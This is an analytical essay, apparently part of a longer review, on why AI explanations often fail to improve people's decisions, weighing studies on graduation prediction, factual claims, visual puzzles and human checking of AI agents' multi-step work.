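An explanation can fail to improve decisions for at least three reasons: it contained nothing useful, people had nothing left to gain from it, or people didn't absorb the useful information it contained. Only the third counts against perfect internalisation. The pooled analyses can't distinguish between these reasons because an effect size doesn't measure what an ideal user would have gained.

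Random highlights are the simplest example of an explanation with nothing useful in it. The persuasive arguments for wrong LSAT answers contain almost nothing useful, since they were written to support an answer whether or not it was right. The highlights on beer and book reviews are an example of the second cause, because people had already read and understood the words.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the second cause can be mistaken for the third. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then answered again after seeing a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time. The researchers had assumed that people would read the AI's explanations in detail. To catch anyone who wasn't paying attention, they hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the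 wrong option, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it.

That is striking evidence that people don't read everything, but it doesn't show that their decisions suffered. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case. Everyone shown it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI's suggestion matched, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion. This figure combines groups with and without explanations, so the suggestion alone may account for the whole gain. People who took less than two seconds over their final answer were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases.

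*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who judged factual claims with an AI's help said they used its explanations more when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). They may have neglected explanations when they most needed to examine them, or they may have been right to use explanations of wrong answers less because those were less convincing. Some participants found explanations of the AI's uncertainty hard to follow, and one described the AI as "very contradictory and confused" on some of the claims. This could mean that the participant failed to absorb useful, accurate explanations, or that the AI's reasoning really was confused and the participant understood it correctly.

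The results on the visual puzzles are also hard to interpret. People working alone solved only a quarter of the harder set, so they had plenty of room to improve. But nobody measured whether the explanations contained enough information to expose the AI's mistakes, and if they didn't, even a careful reader would have done no better.

Stronger candidates for the third cause come from tasks where the mistake is somewhere on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the standard display, which listed the steps along with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their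 final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

Even here, people may absorb what the display contains and still miss an error. The researchers found that participants' standards for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked, so some may have seen what the agent did and considered it acceptable. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people became surer of their decisions without making noticeably better ones.

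The apartment experiments remain the best evidence for the third cause. The harm from showing the coefficients largely disappeared when a warning pointed out something already on the screen, so people must have been able to use the information once they noticed it.

Researchers could add the same kind of test to other experiments. After the main task, they could point half the participants to the part of the explanation that exposes a mistake and let everyone answer again. If those participants corrected the mistake much more often than the rest, the explanation contained useful information they had missed. If they still couldn't correct it, either the explanation didn't contain enough information or they couldn't follow it, and asking them to restate the explanation in their own words would help show which.
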